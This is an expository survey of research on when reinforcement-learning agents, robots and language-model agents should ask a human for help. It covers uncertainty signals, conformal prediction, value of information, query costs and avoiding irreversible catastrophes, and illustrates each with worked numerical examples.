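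**Disagreement in an ensemble.** *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) introduces Requesting Confidence-Moderated Policy advice (RCMP), which gives one neural network several output layers, or heads, that each estimate the value of every action. The heads start from different random weights, so their estimates differ until experience brings them together. RCMP computes the variance of the estimates for each action and averages it over the actions, and the agent asks for help when the result is high. If five heads value the detour round the carpet at 2.0, 2.1, 2.1, 2.1 and 2.2, the variance is 0.004. If they value crossing at 4, −5, 4, −5 and 2, it is 17.2. The average of the two variances is about 8.6, so the robot asks for help.

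Da Silva and colleagues tested RCMP with five heads on a grid with holes and on the Atari game Pong. On the grid, it tied for best with a rule that gave advice wherever the teacher's own action values differed widely, and it used less advice. In Pong, it did better than that rule, random advice and no advice, and again stopped asking well before its advice budget ran out. The Pong result comes from 20 runs, and the published curves show only 60% confidence intervals. Ensemble variance has become a common measure of uncertainty, although Nuttall (2022) notes in *Uncertainty Methods in Active Reinforcement Learning* that researchers have done little to compare it with other measures.

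A learner can ask for help when its **return has high variance**. The return is the discounted total of future rewards. Suppose a robot next to a trap has an even chance of a return of +10 or −10, while a robot elsewhere always gets 0. Both have an expected return of 0, but the variance is 100 for the first and 0 for the second. *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Singi, He and colleagues, 2023) introduces HULA, an agent that asks for help when this variance is above a threshold.

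HULA learns the variance in much the same way as it learns values. If R is the return from now on, r the next reward and R′ the return after that, then R = r + γR′, and so

E[R²] = r² + 2γr·E[R′] + γ²·E[R′²].

(The formula printed in the paper omits the r in the middle term.) HULA updates its estimate of E[R²] after each step and subtracts the square of the expected return to get the variance. It needs no teacher during training. Singi and colleagues compared it with an agent that learned when to call an expert from a penalty on each call, and that agent made about 70,000 calls during training. On a grid with traps, the two did equally well when allowed the same number of calls after training. On a grid where the agent could see only the 5 × 5 cells around it, HULA did better when it could make between about three and eight calls.

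The agent trained with the expert did better than HULA on a grid with a risky shortcut. It had learned to head for the shortcut because it could call for help there, whereas HULA had learned to avoid the danger and took a longer route.

**Stalled progress.** The last signal is a drop or stall in the learner's performance, regardless of its confidence. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika, 2025) introduced SPARQ, a method in which a robot asks for help when its performance drops by more than a set amount or fails to improve for a set number of steps. It must then wait before asking again. On a simulated robot arm learning to pick up a cube, SPARQ reached 100% success, compared with 61% without help. It used 13.2% of its query budget, about half as much as a learner that asked at every opportunity. But a learner that asked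 at random also reached 100%, using 12.6% of the budget. The experiment therefore shows that occasional help was enough for this task, but gives no evidence that asking when progress stalls works better than asking at random. Muraleedharan and Anamika attribute the tie to the simplicity of the task.

### Three hard cases

Each signal can falsely indicate ignorance or fail to detect it. A false indication can occur when two actions are equally good or when the outcome depends on chance. Ignorance can go undetected when every model in the ensemble confidently makes the same mistake.

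| Signal | Two equally good actions | Pure chance | Shared confident error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close action values | Asks every time | Chance alone does not trigger a question | Misses it if the wrong values are far apart |
| Ensemble disagreement about values | Stops asking once the estimates converge | Stops asking once the heads agree on the average | Misses it |
| Unfamiliarity | Asks only while the situation is new | Asks only while the situation is new | Catches it only if the situation looks new |
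| High variance of return | A tie does not trigger a question | Keeps asking | Misses it if the predicted variance is low |
| Stalled progress | Does not ask while either action brings progress | May ask after a run of bad luck | Catches it late, and only if measured progress suffers |

Ties cause more trouble when the learner copies a teacher than when it estimates values. Suppose one teacher always goes round the carpet to the left and another always goes to the right. A robot that copies both perfectly will give each route a probability of 50%, so its choice of action is as uncertain as it can be. If it asks whenever that choice is uncertain, it will never stop asking.

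In *Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers*, Nguyen and Daumé compared methods for deciding when to ask for help on a grid where every route reached the goal in eight steps, so the ideal number of questions was zero. Only one method, based on predicted progress, learned to stop asking with every type of teacher. They then had agents follow written directions through photographs of real buildings. When the teacher chose at random among acceptable actions instead of always giving the same one, the query rate of an uncertainty-based learner rose from 30.5% to 38.9%. The progress-based learner's rate rose only from 27.8% to 29.6%, and it succeeded more often. However, it had to be told its distance from the goal whenever it asked for help and at the end of each task, and a human teacher might find that distance hard to estimate.

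A learner facing chance events needs to distinguish *epistemic* uncertainty, which more information could remove, from randomness in the world itself. A KWIK learner does this correctly. To predict a biased coin's probability of heads to within ε = 0.1 with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), it needs to reply "I don't know" at most (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) times, or about 185. It then stops asking because it has estimated the odds, even though it still can't predict the next toss. RCMP is meant to behave the same way, since its heads estimate averages and their estimates can match on the average result of a gamble.

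HULA doesn't make this distinction. On its fully visible grids, the robot moved in the direction it chose only 45% of the time and otherwise moved at random, so it could learn the best policy and still face high variance next to a trap. Calling the expert helped only because the expert's moves never slipped. A person who could only name the right direction would have added nothing. On the grid with limited vision, much of the variance came from the robot not knowing where it was, which the expert did know. High variance therefore shows that a lot is at stake, but the designer has to judge whether the teacher can reduce it.

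A shared error is the hardest to detect because nothing inside the learner reveals it. RCMP's heads share most of their network and much of their training data. Da Silva and colleagues warn that bias can artificially shrink the variance, and they train each head on a different sample of experiences to reduce this. But if none of the experiences include a carpet, all five heads may value crossing at about 4.5, and the variance will be close to zero. Amir and colleagues saw a similar problem in a learner trained on a version of Pac-Man without power pellets, the items that let Pac-Man eat ghosts. It had learned to give the pellets little weight, and when they were restored, its play did not improve until a teacher stepped in.

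A learner that is confident but wrong can detect its error by checking its progress, provided it measures progress correctly. If a robot measures progress only by its distance to the mop cupboard, it will find no reason to ask for help as it drips across the carpet, because every step brings it closer.

### Handing over control

In interactive imitation, the teacher may take over for a while instead of answering a question with a single action, so the learner has to decide when to hand over control and when to take it back. Many of these methods extend DAgger, which has the teacher label the states that the learner reaches. This can keep the learner's total error from growing with the square of the task's length.

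*ASKDAGGER* (2025) notes that this method requires continuous input from the teacher and can be unsafe because it lets a half-trained policy act. One variant, HG-DAgger, lets a person take over whenever they see fit. This requires fewer labels, but the person has to watch all the time. Other variants let the robot decide when the person should take over.

ThriftyDAgger, by Hoque and colleagues, is one of these, and it combines two of the signals above with a limit on how much human help the robot uses. It measures novelty by how much an ensemble of policies disagrees about the next action. It measures risk with a learned estimate of the robot's chance of completing the task from its current state, where a lower chance means higher risk. The robot hands control to a person if either measure is too high, so it asks for help at a familiar doorway where it often gets stuck and also in an unfamiliar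 room where nothing has gone wrong yet. The designer specifies what share of the time a person can help, and the program uses recent scores to set thresholds that fit that share. The robot takes back control only when risk is low and its proposed action is close to the person's. These conditions are stricter than those for keeping control, which prevents control from passing back and forth every few steps.

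Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, studied when people choose to take over by recording eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks, about 200,000 steps in all. People took over after a stretch in which the robot had made no progress or had lost ground. The quality of the robot's current action hardly differed between moments when people took over and moments when they didn't, whereas many earlier simulations assumed that people step in when that action is poor. The people's corrections were also worse than a well-trained policy's actions, and sometimes followed a different plan, such as grasping an object from the other side.

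If a person takes over only after progress stalls, the mistake may lie many steps back, and a lack of intervention doesn't mean that each step was right. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated supervisor that is more likely to step in when progress over the last k steps falls below a threshold. Tests with this supervisor ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as tests with real people. Tests with a simulated supervisor that reacted to single poor actions matched that order less closely.

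The learning method Q-OIL treats a person's correction as a promising action to try. It adds a bonus to the reward for each step that the person controlled. It estimates the value of future states with a second model trained without the bonus, so that the bonus doesn't make the situations that led to the takeover look attractive. In tests on real two-armed robots, Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 attempts, while the best comparison method never succeeded. When pouring coffee beans from a test tube, Q-OIL succeeded in 70% of 10 attempts, compared with 30% for the other method. It also needed fewer interventions on both tasks, though these are small samples.

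### Sets of plausible actions

The methods described so far all need a threshold, which most designers choose by trial and error. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that sets the threshold from a chosen error rate. KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies it to robots whose next step comes from a language model. Suppose a person asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The language model lists possible next steps as multiple-choice options and gives each a probability. These probabilities may be badly overconfident, so KnowNo adjusts for this using practice tasks with known answers.

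The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect N practice tasks that resemble the ones the robot will face. For each, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate ε and sort the scores from lowest to highest. Let q be the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
3. On a new task, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
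4. If exactly one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask the person.

With 99 practice tasks and ε = 0.1, q is the 90th score. If that score is 0.75, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 25%. If it assigns 55% to the plastic bowl, 35% to the metal one and 5% to each of two other steps, it keeps both bowls and asks for help. If the plastic bowl had 85%, it would go ahead without asking.

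The set contains the correct option with probability at least 1 − ε if the new task comes from the same source as the practice tasks. The new task's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This guarantee holds however poor the language model is. A worse model gives lower probabilities to correct options, which raises q, so the sets become larger and the robot asks for help more often.

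The 90% guarantee is an average over all tasks, including those where the robot asks. Suppose that in 100 tasks the robot asks 80 times, always with the correct option in the set, and acts alone 20 times, of which 10 are wrong. The sets contain the correct option 90% of the time, but the robot is right only half the time when it acts alone. Errors also add up in tasks with many steps. If each step of a ten-step plan had an independent 90% guarantee, the whole plan would be right only about 35% of the time. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole sequences, using the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step in the sequence.

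The guarantee fails if new tasks differ from the practice ones, such as when the robot moves to another home or its owner starts to phrase requests differently. A learner can also cause such a shift itself if its actions change the situations it meets. The correct step must also be on the list, so KnowNo adds an option meaning "none of these". Even then, the task succeeds only if the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the step.

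Conformal prediction does not solve all three hard cases either. If the owner asks for a cup and two identical ones each have a probability of 50%, the robot may keep both in its set of options and ask unnecessarily. Chance in how an action turns out doesn't trigger a question, because the set concerns which action is correct. Confident errors in the practice tasks raise the scores, but they may be too rare to move the threshold. If 5% of requests involve a metal bowl and the robot microwaves the bowl every time without asking, it can still satisfy its 90% guarantee. A designer can calibrate such requests separately, but this takes at least nine practice examples of each kind of request for a 90% guarantee and 99 for a 99% guarantee.

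## What an answer is worth and what a question costs

A learner may know that it is ignorant and still have no good reason to ask. Suppose the household robot must clean a stained wooden table. Soap will certainly give a result worth 5. An unfamiliar polish gives a result worth 10 if it suits the wood, which the robot thinks is 40% likely, and 0 if it doesn't. The polish is worth 4 on average, so without help the robot uses soap. If the owner could say for certain whether the polish suits the wood, the robot would use polish after a yes and soap after a no, for an expected result of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. The answer is therefore worth 2, the increase from 5 to 7, and the robot should ask if the trouble of asking counts for less than 2 on the same scale.

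This quantity is the *value of information*:

value of information = expected value of the best choice after the answer − expected value of the best choice now.

*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) traces the idea to Howard's 1966 work. Engineers have since applied it to robots' questions, selecting which calculations a program runs, and assistants that receive unclear instructions.

Now suppose the cupboard also holds bleach, which is equally likely to give a result worth 4 or to ruin the table, an outcome worth −10. An answer about the bleach is worth nothing, because soap is the better choice even if the bleach works. A learner that wants as much information as possible would still ask about the bleach first, since the answer would remove 1 bit of uncertainty, slightly more than the 0.97 bits for the polish. *Search as Computation Allocation* shows that choosing questions by information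 and choosing them by value agree when the learner's task is to state probabilities and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. The two can differ when the learner has to pick an action.

### Looking more than one question ahead

Suppose the owner's answers about the polish are right only 60% of the time. If the owner says the polish is suitable, the probability that this is true rises from 40% to 50%, and the polish is then worth 5, the same as soap. If the owner says it is unsuitable, the robot uses soap, as it would have without asking. Neither answer improves the result, so the question is worth nothing.

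Two such answers can be valuable together. If the owner and a neighbour each have a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, both will call the polish suitable 24% of the time. The probability that it is suitable is then 60%, so the polish is worth 6 and the robot gains 1 by switching. The pair of answers is therefore worth 0.24. The robot can save money by asking the neighbour only if the owner says yes, which happens 48% of the time. It then asks 1.48 questions on average, so the plan is worthwhile if each question costs less than about 0.16. A robot that looks only one question ahead will never ask the owner, because it values the first answer at zero.

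Economists have known about this since Radner and Stiglitz described it in 1984. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) explains that one action usually remains the best over a range of beliefs, so a little information may not change the decision. This also affects how a learner should divide its questions. If there were two unfamiliar polishes, asking one question about each would be worth nothing, while asking two about the same polish would be worth 0.24. Frazier and Powell found in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information* that with many identical options, it is often better to ignore some and learn more about the rest.

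In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved general results about such problems for a learner that pays a fixed cost c for each piece of evidence. If looking one step ahead favours asking, a learner that plans further should also ask, so a learner that looks only one step ahead may stop too early but never too late. The best strategy also asks, on average, at most as many questions as the value of perfect information divided by c. For the polish that is 2/c, or 20 questions at a cost of 0.1 each. A single run can take more questions, because a yes and a no cancel out and leave the robot where it began.

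Hay and colleagues also showed that a learner can't always choose the best question by scoring each option separately and asking about the one with the highest score. In their example, one option is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, another is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and a fallback has a known value. Finding out the value of either uncertain option reduces the learner's total by 0.2. If the fallback is worth 0, the learner should look at the first option, for a net gain of 0.05. If the fallback is worth 1, it should look at the second, for a net gain of 0.20, even though the two uncertain options haven't changed. Discovering that the second option is poor is more useful in this case because the learner can take the better fallback instead.

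### Paying to see the reward

Krueger and colleagues study *active reinforcement learning*, in which an agent makes many decisions, unlike the robot with the stained table, and loses an amount c of reward each time it chooses to see a reward. In the simplest version, a *bandit* problem, the agent chooses among the same options in each of n rounds. Its regret is how far its total reward, after these deductions, falls short of what it would have earned by always choosing the best option.

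In an ordinary bandit problem, where rewards are always visible, the worst-case regret of the best method grows in proportion to n^(1/2). With a fee for each observation, it grows in proportion to n^(2/3). Over a million rounds, these rates give regrets of roughly 1,000 and 10,000. Krueger and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agent loses in telling two similar options apart, which a rough calculation illustrates. If the average rewards differ by Δ, the agent needs on the order of 1/Δ² observations to find out which option is better. Without a fee, each trial of the worse option loses only Δ, so the agent loses about 1/Δ in total. With a fee, the agent pays c per observation however close the options are, for a total of c/Δ². An agent that gives up and picks the wrong option loses nΔ. The worst gap is the one at which the agent loses as much by learning as by giving up. Without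 a fee, this occurs at Δ = n^(−1/2), and the loss is n^(1/2). With a fee, it occurs at Δ = (c/n)^(1/3), and the loss is c^(1/3)n^(2/3).

Two of the most popular exploration methods also fail when there is a fee. An *optimistic* agent treats each uncertain option as if it were as good as it plausibly could be, then picks the best. *Thompson sampling* draws one plausible set of rewards at random and acts as if it were true. An agent can use either method to choose which option to try, but not to decide when to pay. Whatever rewards it assumes, it would get the same reward without the fee, so paying always looks worse than not paying.

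*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates the problem with a corridor that has a small coin at the near end and a large one at the far end. The agent can see what a coin is worth only if it first pushes a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent starts by overestimating both coins equally, so it takes the nearer one without pushing the button. Because it never sees the reward, it never lowers its estimate, and it keeps collecting the small coin forever. The paper's method separates exploration from the estimates of value. At intervals that grow longer over time, the agent tries to do whatever it has done least often, including pushing the button.

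For the bandit problem, an agent could in principle compute the exact value of each query by considering every sequence of results it might see. With two options and 1,000 rounds, this would mean on the order of a trillion possible states of knowledge. Krueger and colleagues therefore propose a shortcut called the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent estimates how many queries in a row it would take for the second-best option to catch up with the best:

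m = 2((T + 1)Δ)², rounded up,

where T is how often the agent has seen the rival's reward and Δ is the estimated gap. It takes the smallest such number among the rivals. It then pays for the next observation only if

c × m < α × (expected loss from committing to the current favourite for all remaining rounds),

where α is a constant that the designer sets. Suppose the agent has seen the rival's reward nine times and estimates that it trails by 0.2. Then m is 2 × (10 × 0.2)² = 8, and at a fee of 2 a change of mind would cost 16. With α = 1, the agent keeps paying as long as it expects to lose more than 16 by committing now. Near the end there are too few rounds left for that, and it stops for good.

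In simulations of 10,000 rounds, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it did reasonably well at fees of both 2 and 50. Some of the alternatives didn't account for the fee and did badly at one of the two. This rule was also less sensitive to the choice of α than a fixed stopping time was to the choice of time.

### Rewards that no decision depends on

It is never worth a fee to learn a reward that every plan collects, such as the reward for the opening position in chess. Krueger and colleagues test whether agents can avoid such queries in the long Y, a corridor that forks at the end. An agent that knows the layout should query only the rewards of the two states at the tips of the fork.

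Their method estimates the value of each reward separately. It compares the policy the agent would choose now with the one it would choose if it knew that reward, then queries the state a number of times equal to

k × (episodes remaining) × (value of information per episode) / c,

where k controls how eager the agent is to ask. If knowing a reward would add 0.5 per episode, 100 episodes remain, the fee is 10 and k is 1, the agent should query that state five times. In the corridor the value is zero, and so is the number of queries. An agent can also learn the layout without paying anything, so it may do best to explore first and ask later.

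Over 4,096 episodes in the long Y, this method did better than methods that query every state equally often. On a simple chain of states with a reward only at the end, it asked too often and did worse than a method that used simulations to choose a single number of queries for every state. When the fee was high, an agent that never asked also did remarkably well on the chain. Krueger and colleagues suspect that the chain was hard to learn and that the agents' optimistic starting beliefs helped. They describe the results as preliminary, and the environments had at most a few dozen states and actions.

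Later researchers relaxed some of the assumptions. In *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Vandenhof built a value-of-information rule into a neural-network learner that could request a teacher's advice at a fixed cost. It collected more reward than other methods in a maze and in the Atari game Freeway. In *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025), the learner can, at a cost, see the results of several options in one round, including those it didn't choose.

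Charging an agent a fee for each question doesn't model an absent teacher well. When a supervisor leaves for the evening, the task stays the same, but the agent can't get a rating however much it pays. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that can see some rewards only at certain times or places, and others never. An agent that is curious about every unseen reward would spend its time trying to observe rewards it can never see. The paper's agent instead tries repeatedly to observe each reward and, if it never succeeds, assumes the reward is as low as possible. In one example, going up leads to gold, going right leads to a snake, and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure, but the agent can never see which. It tries left enough times to establish this and then always chooses the gold, even though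 left may lead to the treasure. Kazemipour and colleagues proved the first limit on how much experience an agent needs to behave this way, and their method learned faster than an earlier one in more than four dozen small test environments.

### What a question costs the person

In a simulation, the designer chooses c. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) measured part of the real cost using Simon, a humanoid robot. Eighteen people taught Simon three kitchen skills by moving its arm, and after two demonstrations of each skill the robot asked two questions.

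| Type of question | Example | Seconds to ask | Seconds to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | The robot pours, and asks whether it can do it like this | 14.1 | 3.3 |
| Demonstration | The robot moves its hand, and asks how to add salt from there | 7.4 | 24.1 |
| Feature | The robot asks whether it can pour from different heights | 9.6 | 7.2 |

Label questions were the quickest to answer, but the person first had to watch the robot perform the whole movement. Including that time, label and feature questions took about 17 seconds each and demonstration questions about 31. Thirteen of the 18 participants thought the feature questions were the smartest. Ten found label questions the easiest to answer, though the differences were not statistically significant. Some people misunderstood the feature questions and needed to hear them again. Without those cases, the average answer took 4.1 seconds.

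Fast answers can also leave things out. One participant said yes to a question about pouring cereal, then wrote in the survey that this "would only work for a full box". The experiment could not show which type of question taught the robot most per second, because Cakmak and Thomaz scripted the questions, didn't train a learner on the answers, and used each type with only one skill. But people seem to favour feature questions when they are the learners. In a separate experiment, 12 people learned tasks from videos and could ask the experimenter questions. They asked an average of 41 each in about 25 minutes, and 82% of the questions were about some feature of the task, such as whether it mattered how they held a block.

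How often the robot asks matters too. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people teach the robot Simon concepts made of paper shapes, such as a house, which was a pink triangle above a square of any colour. In one session, Simon never asked questions. In the others, it asked after every example, only when the teacher's examples had stopped being informative, or only when the teacher invited questions.

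When the robot asked nothing, only six of the 24 people taught it the concept exactly. Results were better in all three sessions with questions, which did not differ significantly from one another. Everyone taught the silent robot first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. People rated the robot easiest to teach when it asked questions constantly, and one said this was "really easy because I didn't have to think". Others felt bombarded or peripheral to the lesson. When participants had to choose, two thirds preferred a robot that waited for an invitation to ask questions over one that decided for itself when to ask occasional questions.

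People answered a smaller share of the robot's questions when there were fewer of them, the opposite of what Cakmak and colleagues expected. The robot could ask the teacher to change only one of the two shapes at a time, so some of its questions were just steps towards a useful one. These made up a larger share of the questions in the sessions with fewer questions, and people often noticed that the robot already had the answer. The questions didn't shorten the lessons, because people kept teaching after the robot had learned the concept. A robot that also shows when it has learned enough might save more of the teacher's time than one that only chooses its questions well.

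The order of questions may also affect the answers. *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning* argues that questions chosen only for the learner's benefit can slow a teacher down and cause more errors, and proposes taking the flow of the questions into account. As the polish example shows, even a modest loss of accuracy can make an answer useless. A person who receives too many requests may also start approving them without reading them.

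### Several agents, one person

By 2026 many people were running several language-model agents at once, and a question from one agent can delay the answer to another agent's question. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study agents whose tasks each lack one piece of information, such as the longest acceptable delivery time for a purchase. In each period, an agent can search old records for the information or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also submit a question, keep working or searching while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. The person is available in any period with probability a and answers one question at a time.

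The total cost has four parts. A task costs w for every period it remains unfinished, each search costs c, each submitted question costs κ for the interruption, and each answer costs η for the person's time. If the information is in the records with probability p, and a search finds it there with probability α, then after k failed searches the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

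With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of finding the information. The chance for the next search falls to 21% after one failure and to 2% after five, because by then the information is probably not there.

An agent with no other work left can follow two limits on the number of failed searches. One determines when it submits its question, and the other when it stops searching while the question is waiting. Searching during the wait is worthwhile as long as

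q(k) × (η + w/a) > c,

because a success saves the cost of the answer and an average wait of 1/a periods. If w and η are 1, a is 0.5 and c is 0.1, the agent should stop after five failures. When it should submit the question depends on κ. It should ask at once if an interruption costs up to 1.5, after three failures if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60.

Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than an idle one, because it can work while it waits. In one example, an agent with nothing else to do should search first, but the same agent with one period of work left should ask immediately, which raises the probability that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. In the same example, letting the agent withdraw its question raises that probability by the same amount, yet lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55. How rarely agents ask is therefore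 a poor measure of how well they use a person's time.

The person also has to decide whom to answer first. A natural rule is to give each question a priority based on its own task, such as its urgency, but Wang and colleagues prove that no rule of this kind is always best. They give an example with a person who is always available and searches that always find the information if it is there:

| Task | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that the records hold the answer |
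|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.10 instead of 6.14. If C is waiting too, they should answer B first, for a cost of 7.36 instead of 7.65. Task A will probably be resolved without the person's help in the meantime, which leaves them free to answer C. As with the fallback in Hay and colleagues' example, adding a third item reverses the order of the other two.

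Solving the problem exactly takes too long when there are many tasks, so Wang and colleagues approximate the solution by solving each task alone and each pair of tasks together. The extra cost of a pair, compared with its two tasks alone, comes from sharing the person. Suppose two agents can only wait for an answer, their delays cost 4 and 1 per period, and the person is available half the time. The less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, at a cost of 1 each, so the extra cost is 2. The policy adds these extra costs to the costs of the separate tasks, then chooses the actions with the lowest expected total.

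Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this policy cost an average of 0.07% more than the optimum, and 1.87% more in the worst case. On average, it cost 18% less than always asking about the most urgent task, 29% less than having each agent search once and then ask, and 31% less than asking in random order. Most of this reduction comes from weighing search against asking for each task. A policy that did this but ignored the effect on other tasks cost 1.24% more than the optimum on average, and 21% more in the worst case. Accounting for that effect matters more when more agents compete for the person's attention. With 48 tasks, it reduced costs by 12%.

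Wang and colleagues also had language-model agents choose suppliers from documents, with a scripted person to answer their questions. The policy had the lowest average cost in all four settings, though it tied with two others in one of them. Compared with the policy that ignores other tasks, it saved the most, 11% on average, when the person was rarely available and searches were expensive. The saving varied widely across the ten sets of tasks, but the model predicts a similar average of 9%.

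The agents made no mistakes in this test, and the model assumes that neither they nor the person ever will. It also assumes that an agent never acts on a guess, though many real agents do. The model requires an estimate of how often the person is available, and when that estimate was too low by 0.2, the simpler policy did better on average.

### Learning whether help will help

A person who answers promptly may still be unable to help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that explore places such as tunnels while a supervisor watches on a map and can direct them by placing waypoints. Many such robots send an alert when they have stopped moving. Jiang and colleagues instead trained a robot to send an alert when it was unlikely to make progress alone and the supervisor was likely to help.

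The robot learned from records of 134 simulated missions, plus simulated interventions based on how 27 people had supervised robots in an earlier study. Its neural network receives the robot's recent speed and progress and a map of nearby obstacles. It predicts how well the robot would do alone and how much a person's intervention would add, and it estimates the long-term value of sending an alert or carrying on. In training, the robot earned reward for exploring new ground and for alerts that led to more exploration. It lost reward for alerts that brought no improvement, and for unanswered alerts when it then recovered by itself.

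Jiang and colleagues first compared the learned policy with a simple rule that sent an alert when the robot had hardly moved for 12 seconds or had covered no new ground for 10. In simulation, with waypoints like those of novices, the robot explored 217 square metres under the learned policy and 190 under the rule. It covered 16.7 square metres per alert under the policy, compared with 4.7 under the rule. To check that the interventions were useful, the researchers replayed 40 situations with and without an intervention, and the robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help.

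Twenty people then supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors for three ten-minute sessions while also checking its labels for objects it had photographed.

| | No alerts | Simple rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
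| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The differences in area, alerts and workload were statistically significant, but those in trust were not. Workload was highest when the robot sent no alerts. Participants explained that without alerts they had to keep checking on the robot, and that alerts were most useful when they were busy with the photographs. For a person responsible for a robot, answering a well-timed question can take less attention than monitoring a robot that sends no alerts.

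The outdoor study was small, and most participants were novices. It didn't test a rule that sends an alert whenever both predictions cross fixed thresholds. In simulation, a robot using that rule explored 205 square metres with novice-like help, so much of the advantage over the simple rule may come from predicting whether help will be useful, and less from planning ahead. Training also measured usefulness only by the ground covered, so it gave the robot no reason to ask before driving over something fragile.

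## Asking before mistakes that cannot be undone

Suppose a learner must choose between two buttons it has never pressed. One brings a reward of 1 at every step from then on, the other brings 0 at every step, and neither choice can be undone. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Nothing the learner has seen distinguishes the buttons, so over a million steps it has an even chance of missing out on about a million points. Pressing one would reveal which is which, but too late for the learner to use the information. A truthful answer from a teacher beforehand raises the expected total from half a million points to a million.

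### Guarantees that assume recovery

Under an ordinary regret guarantee, the average loss per step tends to zero as the number of steps grows. A learner can achieve this by trying everything, because the loss from early mistakes is averaged over more and more steps. This works only if each mistake eventually stops causing loss. Researchers usually ensure this by returning the learner to the start after each attempt, as in a video game, or by assuming that it can get from any state to any other. Some instead compare the learner only with the best policy from its current state. By that standard, a learner permanently trapped where every action is equally bad has no regret.

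In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that meet this last standard in every environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never be sure that it hasn't missed something better, so it has to keep trying everything. If an action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 63% chance of being destroyed within 100 tries and a 99% chance within 500. Cohen and colleagues proved that any given event eventually either happens or moves permanently out of the agent's reach. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself. The proof assumes that the environment doesn't offer nearly perfect rewards forever, because such rewards would give the agent a reason to stop exploring. The researchers proposed an alternative agent called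 Mentee, which leaves exploration to a teacher.

### Chances that multiply

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) define the payoff at each step as the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. A catastrophe is any harm that later success can't repair. The product of the payoffs is then the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. At each step the learner either acts or queries the teacher, who shows the action they would take. The learner's regret is the teacher's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's.

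Under this rule, a low average error rate can still leave a high risk of catastrophe. A learner that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps is wrong only 1% of the time, but if each mistake carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, its chance of avoiding one is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to tend to zero as the planned number of steps T grows. They also require the share of steps on which the learner asks for help to tend to zero, since otherwise it could succeed by always asking.

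The learner never sees the payoffs, because in practice people find out whether an accident happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the teacher's answers, and it may never meet the same situation twice. Plaut and colleagues assume that an answer also applies, approximately, to similar situations. They call this *local generalization*. If μ(x, a) is the payoff of action a in situation x, and π(x) is the teacher's action there, then for any two situations x and x′

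|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. If L is 1 and the situations are 0.001 apart, a learner that copies the teacher's action from one to the other adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk.

Even with this assumption, the problem has no general solution. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the share of steps on which the learner asks for help tends to zero, the worst-case regret tends to 1, its maximum, which means the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the teacher would certainly have avoided. Their proof divides a line of possible situations into sections. In each section, one of two actions is always safe, and the other is safe at the edges but slightly risky in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the learner identify the safe action in the next.

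Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps, L = 1 and 1,000 queries. In at least 9,000 sections the learner never makes a query and can only guess, so it is wrong on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but together these guesses reduce the chance of survival to e^(−11.25), or about 1 in 77,000.

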